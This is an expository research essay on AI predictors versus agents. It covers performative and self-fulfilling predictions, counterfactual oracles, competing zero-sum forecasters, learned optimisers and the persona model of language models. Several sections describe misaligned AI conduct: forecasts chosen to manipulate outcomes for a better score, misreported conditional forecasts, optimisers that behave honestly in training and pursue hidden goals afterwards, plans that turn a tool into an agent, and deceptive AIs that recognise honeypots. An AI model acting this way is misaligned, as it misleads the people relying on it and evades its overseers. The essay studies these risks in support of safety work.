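When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination beat both, scoring 0.46 higher than the people alone. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns, using an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, but they would have done better by accepting all of the AI's answers. Vaccaro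 and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

Combinations lost 0.27 on tasks with a fixed set of options but gained 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or an image. The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant, though the gain itself was not significantly different from zero.

*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of AI systems, notes that the analysis behind these averages found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022–23. The experiments also gave people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that the typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which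 answers were right.

Among studies in which the AI explained its answers, those with feedback reported a gain of 0.30 over the better of the person or the AI alone, while those without feedback reported a loss of 0.31. The gain is uncertain, and no study varied only feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast. Berger and colleagues also analyzed three studies trial by trial and found that people learned to side with a better AI when they had informative signals. Siding with the better AI would raise the team's accuracy, but a person who learns to accept every answer only delays the action.

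Newer AI hasn't removed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. In its October 2026 run, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Only 54 experiments allowed the second comparison, and leaving out unusual results reduced the shortfall to 0.20. People checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. Since the two analyses cover almost entirely different studies, the larger shortfall doesn't show that human-AI teams have got worse.

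People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of the job, though this part of the analysis was exploratory. The usual arrangement, in which the AI answers the whole question and a person decides whether to agree, may be a poor way to use both. If a predictor already outperforms its users, these experiments give its designer a reason not to let users make the final decision on every case. They are weaker evidence about rare disasters, because most of the 2024 experiments measured overall accuracy.

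In Gwern's account of "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. By the early 2000s, players below grandmaster level were leaving most of the play to programs and winning by choosing well among their suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings in advance.

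Karnofsky told Tallinn that he expected teams of people and computers to surpass human ability in any given field before computers did so alone. Judging by chess, a team's advantage over the computer may last only a few years. But chess is unusually easy to hand over to a computer, because the rules define winning and the worst a blunder can do is lose the game.

### Where people keep the decision

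The clearest reason to keep a reviewer is to catch rare but very harmful errors. Vaccaro and colleagues give radiology and bail decisions as examples, and argue that a person may be worth including even where the AI is cheaper and more accurate on average, if the person reduces the number of disastrous mistakes. That condition needs testing in each case, because a radiologist may catch many small errors but miss the same tumours as the program.

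The law can give an organization a reason to keep a human reviewer who catches no errors. Gwern lists regulation among the things that may slow the adoption of agents, and liability for damages can have the same effect. Suppose a hospital would owe $10,000 for an error by an unsupervised program, but only $2,000 if a doctor had signed off on the decision. At an error rate of 0.1%, the doctor's signature saves the hospital an average of $8 per case and costs $3. The hospital therefore has a good reason to keep the doctor even if she never finds a mistake and patients are no safer.

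People also keep decisions for themselves when they disagree about the goal. A program might forecast that each of a group of defendants has a 20% chance of offending before trial. Detaining them all means locking up five people for every one who would have offended, and a court can't determine from more data whether that is acceptable. An agent would have to be programmed with an answer in advance, so whoever programmed it would decide for every defendant.

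One commenter on Shah's argument thought disagreement could also favour agents. People might trust a machine with explicit, verifiable values more than one controlled by a distant stranger, and groups with different aims might cooperate by building a machine that represents them all. They would first have to agree on those values and find a way to verify them.

Finally, a predictor may serve many people who want different things. Suppose the forecast is a 30% chance of rain. A builder can spend $100 to protect concrete that would cost $1,000 to replace, so he should act whenever the chance is above 10%. A café owner would lose $400 of trade by closing her terrace and $500 if rain caught her with it open, so she should close it only if the chance is above 80%. The same forecast is useful to both, and producing it requires none of these figures, whereas an agent acting for them would need them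 all. But the builder could connect the forecast to a program that orders covers for the concrete, in which case a predictor sold as a standalone product would be embedded in an agent by its buyer.

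## When a prediction changes what it predicts

Rain doesn't depend on the forecast, so a builder and a café owner can safely share one. But if depositors read that a bank is likely to fail, they may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. A prediction that comes true partly because somebody announced it is called self-fulfilling, and the main safety doubt about widely used standalone predictors is that they might make such predictions. A standalone predictor carries out no actions, but its announcements can have large effects. If it picks its answers for the score they will earn, it may pick them for those effects. Whether it does so depends on how engineers built and trained it.

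### A bank run that scores well

Suppose a bank fails with probability 10% if the announced risk is at most 50%, and with probability 95% if the announced risk is higher. A forecaster can announce 10% and be right, or announce 95% and be right. The expected Brier loss is

$$L(q) = (q - p)^2 + p(1 - p)$$

where *q* is the announced probability and *p* is the true one after people have read the announcement. The squared term measures inaccuracy and is zero for both announcements. The other term measures how uncertain the outcome is. Forecasters normally can't do anything about that, but here *p* depends on *q*.

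Announcing 10% gives an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and announcing 95% gives 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. A system that picks the announcement with the best expected score will therefore announce 95%, which improves its expected score by about 0.04 and raises the chance of failure by 85 percentage points.

Changing the scoring rule doesn't help much. Under the logarithmic rule, the other common choice, the expected losses are 0.33 and 0.20, so the run still has the lower expected loss. Hudson (2025) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that the rules that reward honest forecasts also give better expected scores when the outcome is closer to certain.

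A system fitted to past data is not designed to make this comparison. Suppose its data cover 1,000 similar banks, 100 of which failed, and nobody had publicly forecast their risk. Training adjusts the predictor until its outputs are close to the recorded outcomes. Those outcomes have already happened, so no adjustment can make any of the banks more likely to fail. The predictor learns to output a 10% chance of failure, which in this example remains accurate after people read it.

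Checking accuracy afterwards won't show which kind of system you have. If a forecaster announces a 95% chance of failure for each of 1,000 such banks, about 950 will fail, and its calibration will look perfect. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives a formal version of this problem, in which a predictor shapes the data and yet no feasible computation can distinguish its predictions from true outcomes. To find the harm, a regulator would have to estimate how many banks would have failed without the announcements.

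Predictions can also fulfil themselves without any system comparing announcements. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people faced the same choice in five consecutive rounds, and after each round they learned what an AI had predicted they would do. The AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the participants adapted to it, while its method of predicting stayed the same. The effect was small and came from a laboratory task, but anyone looking only at the accuracy figures would have concluded that the AI was getting better.

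### Whether somebody has to build it in

One reader of Karnofsky's 2012 essay argued that only an unusual design would choose its answers this way, so engineers would get self-fulfilling predictions only if they specifically programmed for them.

Another reader doubted this. A system's behaviour follows from ordinary facts about the past, such as how people designed and installed it, and a general predictor may have plenty of data on its own behaviour. It could treat its output as one more part of the world without being told to. The first reader answered that the system would then have to predict its own answer before it could work out what the answer would do, which seemed difficult. But the same reader added that the system would gather evidence about whether it makes self-fulfilling predictions, and once it had started making them, it might not stop.

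For example, suppose the bank's records contain 50 occasions on which the predictor announced a 95% chance of a run and a run followed. A predictor trained on those records could predict that it will announce 95% again and that a run will follow, and so output 95%. It would be repeating a pattern in its data, without comparing how different announcements would score.

For a simple model fitted once to old records, the claim that somebody must build the behaviour in seems right. It is much less safe for a general system that people keep training and using. Hudson lists four ways in which a predictor could come to exploit its influence without anyone intending it:

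- The model searches for the prediction with the best expected score, either by design or because training produced a learned optimiser, a model that itself searches for ways to reach an objective.
- Something other than ordinary training selects between models, such as competition between companies.
- A model trained only on historical data generalises badly to a setting where its predictions have influence.
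- Developers produce powerful models by some process other than gradual correction of errors.

The third of these is hard to rule out by inspecting the training data. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, observe that historical data contain no cases where the oracle's prediction affected the outcome. The oracle might have learned to predict what will happen given the effect of its answer, or what would happen without that answer. Both kinds of prediction fit the data equally well and differ only after people start to rely on the oracle.

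### Stable and optimal predictors

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, turned this distinction into two definitions. They call predictions performative if they influence the outcome they are meant to predict. (The word comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance changes the world instead of describing it, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, explains.) Let θ stand for a predictor's settings, *D*(θ) for the data that arise when people act on its predictions, and ℓ for the loss. A predictor is performatively optimal if its settings are

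$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(Z; \theta)$$

and performatively stable if they satisfy

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(Z; \theta)$$

A predictor is stable if no other θ would do better on the data that the predictor's use has produced, so retraining it on new data would leave it unchanged. It is optimal if no other θ would do better even after counting how switching to that θ would change the data. For the bank, 10% and 95% are both stable, but only 95% is optimal.

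An optimal prediction can also be wrong. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each 10 points added to the forecast add 2 points to the true chance. The stable forecast is 75%, because announcing 75% makes the true chance 75%. The optimal forecast is about 83%, which makes the true chance only about 77%. This forecast is off by nearly 7 points, but its expected loss is 0.1833 rather than 0.1875 because the higher announcement makes the coin more predictable.

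Retraining leads to the stable forecast instead. If the first forecast is 50%, the coin lands heads 70% of the time, so the retrained model forecasts 70%. The next forecasts are 74%, 74.8% and so on towards 75%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges like this when the loss function has a suitable shape and the data don't respond too strongly to the predictor.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, asked whether a better scoring rule could make the best-scoring forecast accurate. Their own bank example is smoother than the one above. If a newspaper's AI announces a run with probability *q*, the true probability becomes

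$$f(q) = q - \tfrac{3}{2}(q - 0.1)(q - 0.6)(q - 0.9)$$

If the system announces 10%, 60% or 90%, the true chance of the run comes to equal the announced figure. But the announcement with the best expected Brier score is 100%, which makes the true chance 94.6%. Its expected loss is 0.054, against 0.09 for an accurate announcement of 90%. A system that maximises its score therefore makes the run more likely and overstates its chance. Retraining, by contrast, settles at 10% if the first announcement is below 60%, and at 90% if it is above 60%.

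This problem extends beyond one formula. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under fairly mild assumptions about how announcements affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly accurate unless it lies at the edge of the possible range. For questions with two outcomes, they can design scoring rules that keep the error arbitrarily small, but only if accuracy matters far more at some probabilities than at others. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for precision near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. For questions with more than two outcomes, no scoring rule can keep the error arbitrarily small.

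Sometimes no prediction can be accurate once it is announced. In Hudson's example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the predictor outputs 90% for these patients, they get the care and 20% die. If engineers retrain it on those results, it outputs 20%, the patients get no extra care and 90% die. Each further round of retraining switches the prediction again. The best-scoring prediction is exactly 70%, the highest that doesn't trigger extra care, and 90% of the patients die under it.

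### What an outer training loop can teach

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether ordinary predictors learn to exploit their influence on the data. They call an incentive hidden if a predictor could improve its performance in a way that its training doesn't teach it to use. The worry is that a harmless-looking change to the training method could reveal the incentive.

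In the simplest test, a program forecasts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if the program forecasts more than 0.5 for one, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. The program can therefore make a bad forecast now to make a later one easier, and it fails the test to the extent that it does so.

Programs trained in the ordinary way, by small corrections after each error, passed. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many programs side by side and periodically replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies drawn from the best 20%. It also varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the programs often failed, even though the measure of performance was the same. A program that happened to forecast above 0.5 got an easier task, scored well and was copied.

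Another test was a game that each program played against its own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but lowered the next round's score by a full point. Krueger and colleagues trained the programs to maximise only the current round's score, so they should have defected. Population-based training again often produced cooperation. More surprisingly, so did Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, without an outer loop. In three of five runs it ended up cooperating 80–90% of the time. A program that rarely changes its behaviour mostly cooperates after cooperating and defects after defecting, so cooperating can appear more rewarding than it is. Leaving out the outer loop is therefore not a complete safeguard.

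Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site whose recommender predicts which type of article each user will click. Showing an article increased the user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Compared with ordinary training, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. This extra change appeared only once accuracy exceeded 60%. Below that, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training, which suggests that a predictor must be fairly accurate before it can exploit the incentive to change users.

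They tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner would benefit from its investment. This largely worked in the two simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

The researchers built all of these toy environments to include the incentive, so the results don't measure how often it matters in real products. But they show why "we only train it to predict" is an incomplete description of a system. A company that tries ten versions of a forecaster on the public and keeps the one with the best record is running an outer loop, even if it trained each version only to predict.

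### Answers that nobody reads

The easiest remedy is to ask only questions whose answers don't depend on whether the prediction is announced, such as when the next eclipse will be or whether a mathematical statement is true. This rules out most questions about markets, elections and epidemics, which are among the questions people most want answered.

A reader in the 2012 discussion suggested a way to keep such questions. The oracle would calculate its answer on the assumption that it was about to print a blank page. If the prediction would be very different with the answer printed, it would add a warning. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, developed a similar idea into a training method for what they call a counterfactual oracle. It works like this:

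1. Someone asks a question that an automatic system will be able to check, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle produces an answer, and a random draw decides whether anybody will read it.
3. In a small share of cases, called erasures, nobody reads the answer. The automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for its accuracy.
4. In all other cases the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

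The reward is

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

where *o* is the answer, *F* the quantity in question, *S* a scoring rule, and *I_E* equals 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle earns something only when nobody reads its answer, so it can't gain from any effect the answer has on readers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same argument by drawing what influences what, and finds no path from the world in which people read the answer to the oracle's reward.

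If depositors stay calm when there is no forecast, the counterfactual oracle announces a 10% risk for the first bank. Announcing 95% would still cause a run, but only in cases where the oracle earns no reward. In the intensive care unit, where staff give extra care only if a forecast calls for it, the oracle announces a 90% risk of death. The patients then get that care and only 20% die. The forecast is 70 percentage points too high, but it is useful to the hospital because it prompts the extra care. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks generally want predictions that will prove false because somebody acted on them.

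The error matters when people want to know what will happen. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Each company earned a fixed amount if the prediction was hidden, or 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction if it was public. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on public ones. For a company that would have earned 6, it learned to predict 6, and the company then earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. An investor who wanted a prediction that would still be correct once published needed 10.5.

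The method also needs a lot of questions. If erasures happen 1% of the time, collecting 1,000 training examples takes about 100,000 questions, and for each example people have to manage without an answer they may badly want. The event in question also has to happen without the answer, so an oracle can learn whether a medical treatment works only if somebody tries it even when the recommendation stays hidden. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning. People still get their answers, but the forecasts then depend on how well the system models a world without those answers.

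When an erasure hides an answer, the operators will also be tempted to ask again, which undermines the scheme. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if the operators ask a second oracle the same question, the first may predict this. The first oracle's hidden answer then has to be accurate for a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, so self-fulfilling predictions can return.

Rubi and Johannes extend the problem to companies that run separate oracles. Suppose two counterfactual oracles both publish forecasts for the bank, and depositors panic if either announces more than a 50% chance of failure. If one announces 95%, the bank will probably fail even if the other's answer is hidden, so the other should announce 95% too. Each answer is correct on the assumption that nobody reads it, and together they sustain the run. They could equally well both announce 10%. An oracle that assumes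 all oracles are silent would avoid this, but Rubi and Johannes know of no way to train one, since no training question gets resolved in a world without oracles.

Another design, from Armstrong and O'Rourke, restricts an oracle to a short list of safe answers. This makes it harder for the oracle to talk its users into something, but it doesn't solve the bank's problem, because a single number is enough to start a run.

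### Two predictors in competition

Hudson's remedy starts from conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if people take a particular action. The hospital asks for the chance of death with extra care and the chance without it. The announcement affects patients only by changing which care they get, so it can't change the chance of death for a given level of care. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an example from the Covid pandemic. If a forecast of many infections always leads to social distancing, and distancing always prevents those infections, no plain forecast can be correct, but a forecast for each policy can be.

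Conditional forecasts create a new incentive to misreport, because they influence the choice of action and the hospital can check only the forecast for the action it takes. For the patients above, the accurate forecasts are a 20% risk of death with care and 90% without. Given these, the hospital provides the care, and the predictor's expected loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the predictor instead announces 95% with care and 90% without, the hospital withholds the care and can't test the false 95% figure. 90% of the patients die, and the expected loss falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that, with a single predictor, any scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike will reward misreporting in some situations if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best.

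Hudson gets around the result by using two or more predictors. With two, each one's score is its own accuracy minus the other's. The hospital takes the more favourable forecast for each option and then picks the option with the better forecast.

Suppose both predictors forecast 95% with care and 90% without. The hospital withholds care and both have a loss of 0.09, so their net scores are zero. If one of them changes its forecast with care to 20%, the hospital gives care. That predictor is now accurate and has a loss of 0.16, while its rival has a loss of 0.7225. It earns a net score of about 0.56 by switching, so the shared false forecast can't last. A predictor also gains nothing by steering the hospital towards predictable outcomes, because they are just as predictable for its rival.

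Hudson proves that whenever no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts (an equilibrium), the decision-maker takes the action she would choose if she knew the truth. She doesn't have to write down how much she values each outcome, as she would if she were rewarding the predictor for good results. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring can ensure she takes that action, so developers are unlikely to get honest conditional forecasts by accident.

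The experiments used an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Hudson deliberately gave the predictors an incentive to manipulate by letting training account for how each forecast would change the decision. Without the zero-sum score, the predictor became more accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took but much less accurate across all the actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With the zero-sum score, both accuracy and results kept improving.

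Hudson then tried to train manipulation out of predictors that had already learned it. Removing the incentive helped, but making two slightly different versions of the same model compete removed the manipulation faster and more completely, perhaps because the more accurate version gained by getting a neglected action tried. A developer may therefore not need two separately built systems.

Some of the approach's drawbacks lie in its assumptions. The main theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities, whereas real predictors will have different information and make different mistakes. Forecasts for actions that nobody takes can still be somewhat wrong. The actions also need detailed descriptions, because if a diner asks only which restaurant she would enjoy most, the forecast can still influence which meal she orders there. Detail makes the list of actions long, but Hudson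 shows that the decision-maker can repeatedly compare one half of the remaining options with the other, so 1,000 options take about ten comparisons. Commitment may be the hardest condition to meet, because when two predictors disagree, the hospital has to follow the agreed rule even if its doctors would rather trust the gloomier forecast.

### Training for blindness to consequences

A more direct remedy is to build an oracle that chooses its answer without considering the answer's effects. Rubi and Johannes call such an oracle consequence-blind. It treats the rest of the world as fixed, so it has no incentive to influence anyone.

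Oesterheld and colleagues describe several training methods, including retraining, that hold fixed the outcome probabilities produced by the last forecast and improve the next forecast against them. Under suitable conditions, these methods settle on a forecast that is accurate once people have read it, without ever comparing one self-fulfilling forecast with another. However, which forecast emerges depends on accidents of history, such as the first announcement in their bank example. This is safer than a system that seeks out a bank run, but a run can still happen.

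It is also unclear whether a system trained with a blind method stays blind in use. Rubi and Johannes think blindness is unlikely to arise by default and say that nobody currently knows how to structure training to make it more likely. One option is to keep the oracle from learning that it exists. But it might infer this from simple facts, such as that machines can make predictions, and removing those facts could make it a worse predictor. Even a blind oracle with an accurate picture of the world might find a system just like itself in that picture, try to predict that system's answer, and so settle on a self-fulfilling forecast.

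In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) would forbid developers to train a predictor, or choose between versions of it, based on the effects of its published answers. Separate code that people can inspect would choose between self-fulfilling forecasts. Somebody still has to decide how that code should choose. In the bank example, almost everyone would choose 10%, but when a share price will rise or fall depending on the forecast, buyers and sellers want opposite answers. Rubi and Johannes note that asking an oracle to pick the answer that is better for humanity brings back the problem of specifying human values, which people had hoped to avoid by building an oracle instead of an agent.

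## Goal-seeking inside a system built to predict

Choosing to build an oracle instead of an agent determines what happens to the system's answers, but it has much less effect on how the system finds them. Some ways of finding an answer amount to pursuing a goal. A planning oracle, for example, searches for the highest-scoring plan. Training may create a similar search inside a network that its designers meant only to forecast. A network that predicts human writing also has to predict people, who have goals of their own.

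### What a planning oracle leaves unexplained

In his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky called four parts of the Google Maps AGI "magical" because nobody had said how they worked. These parts work out what the user wants, model the world, search for a plan and explain it to the user. An agent needs nearly all of them too, so he expected the two designs to be much more similar internally than externally.

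Karnofsky's pseudocode checks every possible action, but real planners take shortcuts. For road directions, a programmer might use weighted A\*, which explores promising routes first and guarantees only that its answer is within a fixed factor of the best. If the factor is 1.2 and the quickest route takes 50 minutes, the program may return any route of up to 60 minutes. This hardly matters for a drive, but if someone asks an oracle how to get rid of malaria, thousands of very different plans might score almost equally well. The oracle will then return whichever plan its search reaches most easily, so the user's goal only partly determines the plan.

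Karnofsky imagined copying the human way of predicting onto faster hardware. Yudkowsky doubted this would be enough, and gave the Rubik's Cube as an example. It took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. People got there by inventing new algorithms and running them, not by intuition. An oracle that plans better than people would likewise have to do original research and write its own programs, which would make it much harder for its builders to know what was running inside it.

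Explaining the plan is also difficult. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, its full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an oracle recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, the user can't check by hand how the protein will fold. (Another program might check it, but then the user has to trust that program.)

If designers try to fix this by scoring plans partly on how well the user understands them, the search can exploit that score too. In an example that Yudkowsky took from a commenter, a patient asks an oracle for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle answers that he will certainly die soon and that its report is 99.999% reliable. The patient kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate. Scoring only the outcome doesn't help, because a false explanation can earn a high score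 by getting the user to adopt a good plan. If the score depends on how happy the user is, the search will favour explanations that persuade him to take drugs.

All these failures require a search that compares possible explanations by their effect on the user. A display that follows fixed rules doesn't make that comparison. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest against an oracle that has to be good at explaining, which probably includes any oracle whose plans are worth having.

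### Plans that include an agent

Suppose a hospital asks a planning oracle how to cut waiting times. A new staff rota would save 100 hours a month. Connecting the oracle to the booking system, so that it could move appointments whenever a patient cancels, would save 300. The oracle ranks the second plan first simply because that plan would save more hours.

In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong argues that for almost any goal, the best plan will be to turn an AI tool into an agent with that goal. The best plan uses the owner's resources as effectively as possible, and the AI is one of those resources. Turning it into an agent becomes a better plan as the AI gets more capable. Someone reading the plan may not realize that it does this, since it might have someone copy the software into another design, or arrange for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

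A plan that uses an agent can be better than one that spells out every step, because the world is hard to predict. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a series of biological experiments. If each experiment has 10 possible results, a complete written plan for 12 experiments needs 100 billion different instructions for the last one alone. A plan short enough to use has to include something that looks at each result and decides what to do next.

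That something could be a person with access to the oracle. One critic of Soares asked why people couldn't go back after each result and ask again for the best action. For the 12 experiments, that takes 12 questions, and a person can refuse at every step. The hospital could do the same with its rota, though it couldn't ask again every time a patient cancels.

The main objection to Armstrong was that he assumed a request with no constraints. One commenter pointed out that Google Maps, asked for directions to Tunbridge Wells, won't send anyone to Timbuktu. On this view, a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop wouldn't create an agent that makes paperclips forever, because that agent wouldn't stop. The reply was that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop ends the tool's own run but doesn't limit what the plan contains.

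Which side is right depends on the set of actions the search covers. A route planner chooses among roads, so no scoring rule could make it return "build an agent". Armstrong's argument applies only if the search covers software, staff and money, which is what people would want from a general planning oracle. Another commenter imagined a machine with two modules, one of them useless for the current problem. Asked to solve that problem as cheaply as possible, the machine sells the spare module on eBay, though its owner will need it tomorrow. A designer can rule out selling modules, but ruling out every plan that creates an agent requires a reliable way to recognise an agent.

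### Optimisers that training produces

A pure forecaster avoids these problems if it doesn't search for plans. But training might turn it into a learned optimiser, which searches for ways to reach an objective even though nobody designed it to.

The argument for expecting goal-seeking in a predictor is that a network of limited size can't store a separate rule for every question, so a general procedure for working out what will improve the answer may fit the data better. Even ordinary forecasting involves choosing which inputs to concentrate on and which calculations to do first, and training shapes these choices to make the answers more accurate. A more capable network might also represent the computer it runs on and the effects of its answers. It could then use the same procedure to get more computing power, or to choose an answer that makes later questions easier.

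The main reply is that forecasts can't change past data, so training on that data doesn't reward a predictor for influencing the future. A forecast that sacrifices accuracy on one question to make a later one easier raises the loss on the first without lowering it on the second. Each training update therefore weakens whatever part of the network produced that forecast.

This reply fails if the optimiser can tell training from use, forecasts honestly during training and pursues its goal afterwards. On the training data, it looks identical to an ordinary forecaster. But so does a model that forecasts perfectly in training and afterwards outputs only a picture of a paperclip. Nobody expects training to produce that model, so fitting the data well doesn't by itself make the hidden optimiser likely.

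Training also changes a network in many small steps, so a hidden optimiser would have to persist through early, imperfect versions. Suppose an early version mistakes one training example in 1,000 for real use, and each time gives a manipulative answer that adds 0.5 to the loss. Over 10 million examples, training would correct it 10,000 times. These corrections could teach the network to recognise training more reliably, but they could also remove the manipulation, which seems the smaller change. This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary training on fixed data will produce a hidden optimiser, though nobody has measured which change is smaller in a large network.

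An optimiser that exploits its own influence also needs some representation of itself. John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that a predictor would by default treat itself like any other object in the world, with no more insight into its own workings than a new neuroscience student has into her own brain. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, disagreed because training favours simple models. A predictor with enough data about itself would need to represent how it makes predictions, and its network already contains the mechanism that makes them. Reusing that mechanism would be simpler than learning it twice, and would link the predictor's representation of itself to its output.

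Maxwell answered that training data usually contain nothing about the model, and that a compression program isn't especially good at compressing its own source code. He seems right about a model fitted to rainfall records, but his argument is weaker for language models, because their training text now includes descriptions of language models and conversations with earlier ones. Another participant, Lukas Finnveden, expected training to favour self-fulfilling predictions when a model's answers affect the data used to grade it. But he agreed that a model probably wouldn't behave this way if its developers trained it only on data it couldn't affect and then froze it.

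### Predicting people who have goals

A language model can produce goal-directed text without a hidden objective. Suppose it has to continue a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself. To predict what David writes, the model needs some representation of what he wants and what Linda doesn't know. Marks, Lindsey and Olah use this story in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) to explain how a text predictor comes to simulate characters, which they call personas.

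If a developer gives such a model a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant, the most likely next line is a helpful answer. Developers then train the model further on conversations like this. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic argue that this training mostly refines one character, the Assistant, and that most of the system's goal-directed behaviour comes from that character.

Their theory explains some otherwise puzzling results. Models trained to insert security flaws into code without being asked sometimes go on to say they want to harm people. This doesn't happen if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. On their theory, this is because inserting the flaws is then evidence of an obedient character rather than a malicious one. Marks and colleagues also cite Tice and others (2026), who increased the share of training text that describes AIs behaving badly and got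 a worse-behaved assistant. Adding descriptions of good behaviour had the opposite effect.

In another example, researchers began Claude Opus 4's answer with a thought about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips. Developers probably didn't reward that goal, but it is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. A predictor can therefore output a villain's plans just because the text so far suggests that a villain is speaking. If a program carries out those plans, the damage is the same whether the model was pursuing a goal or only predicting text.

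Marks and colleagues leave open whether characters account for all of a network's goal-seeking. One possibility is that the network has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. Another is that the network has no goals of its own and runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program. A third, between these two, is that training produces a mechanism that chooses which character to present.

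Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. It could normally present Alice but switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would truthfully say he doesn't know, so the system would deceive its users without any character lying. Someone who examined only the characters' motives would miss the deception.

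Networks can acquire goals without any characters to imitate, as programs do when they learn Go from scratch by reinforcement learning. As developers extend the later stages of training, language models might acquire goals in the same way. Marks and colleagues think this is possible, but they didn't find that their theory became a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly increased this training.

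### Telling a predictor from an agent

A network that hides a goal of its own and a network that predicts what such an AI would say can produce the same text. In *Agents vs Predictors: Concrete Differentiating Factors*, Hubinger proposes ways to tell them apart. He thinks the predictor is easier to fix, because people can change what it predicts by giving it different information.

One test of whether a model is predicting what a helpful AI would do or is itself trying to help is to give it reliable information about how most helpful AIs behave. If it is predicting a typical helpful AI, this information should change its answers. If it is trying to help, its answers should change less, but probably still somewhat, since what other helpful AIs do may be evidence of what works. The test can therefore rank models, but it can't determine which kind a single model is, and it fails if the model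 doesn't treat the information as true.

Another test uses a honeypot, a staged opportunity to misbehave. Suppose 99% of deceptive AIs would recognise the trap. A tester who has one of those AIs will never see it misbehave, however often she repeats the test. But a predictor that imitates a randomly chosen deceptive AI each time it answers should misbehave about 1% of the time, so 300 independent samples have about a 95% chance of including at least one case of misbehaviour.

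The simplest way to test whether a model is pursuing a goal or only predicting is to fill its prompt with examples of it behaving badly. An agent should still behave well if that serves its goal, whereas a predictor should infer that it is predicting a bad agent and continue the bad behavior.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran a very similar experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, but to find out how long models can carry out simple instructions. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of many short words. On every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best one tested this way made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

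The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with invented histories containing different proportions of errors. They graded each new answer by whether the model had added correctly to the previous total, so an old error didn't automatically make the next answer wrong. Even so, the more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Making the models larger did not reduce this effect. Past mistakes did not affect models that reasoned before answering.

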